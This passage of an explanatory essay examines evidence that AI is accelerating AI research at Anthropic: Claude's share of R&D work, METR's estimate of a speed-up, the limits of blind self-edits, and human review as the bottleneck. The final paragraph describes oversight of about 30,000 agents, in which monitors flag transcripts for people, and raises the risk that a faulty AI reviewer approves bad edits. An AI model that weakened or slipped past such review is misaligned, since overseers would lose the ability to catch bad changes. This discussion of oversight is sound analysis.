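In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development Claude was doing. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, which means doing large parts of a task under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

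These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still have to finish the slowest ones, the next model may arrive only a little sooner. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to measure such shares, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

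A report by METR in November 2026 bears more directly on speed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR examined internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR found that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. The analysis of bottlenecks matters most for what happens next, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted it.

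This is the best evidence so far that improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements. It fits uneasily with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues but doesn't strictly contradict it. Their condition holds staff, computing power and spending fixed, and feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of research while those inputs are growing. But if progress keeps accelerating and returns aren't diminishing, their estimate was probably too low or soon out of date.

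It is much weaker evidence about blind self-edits. At Anthropic, people choose what to work on, Claude can read the code it changes, and researchers keep the old model and can compare the new one with it. Each of these raises the odds that an attempt will succeed or limits the harm if it fails. The engineer-like program has none of these advantages when it alters its weights to see what happens. Even among the coding agents, which could read what they were editing, there was little sign that better agents made better edits.

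Checking may be the hardest part of the loop to speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on the company's most-used internal platform, and automatic monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. Anthropic could speed up its research by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but a faulty reviewer could approve bad edits.
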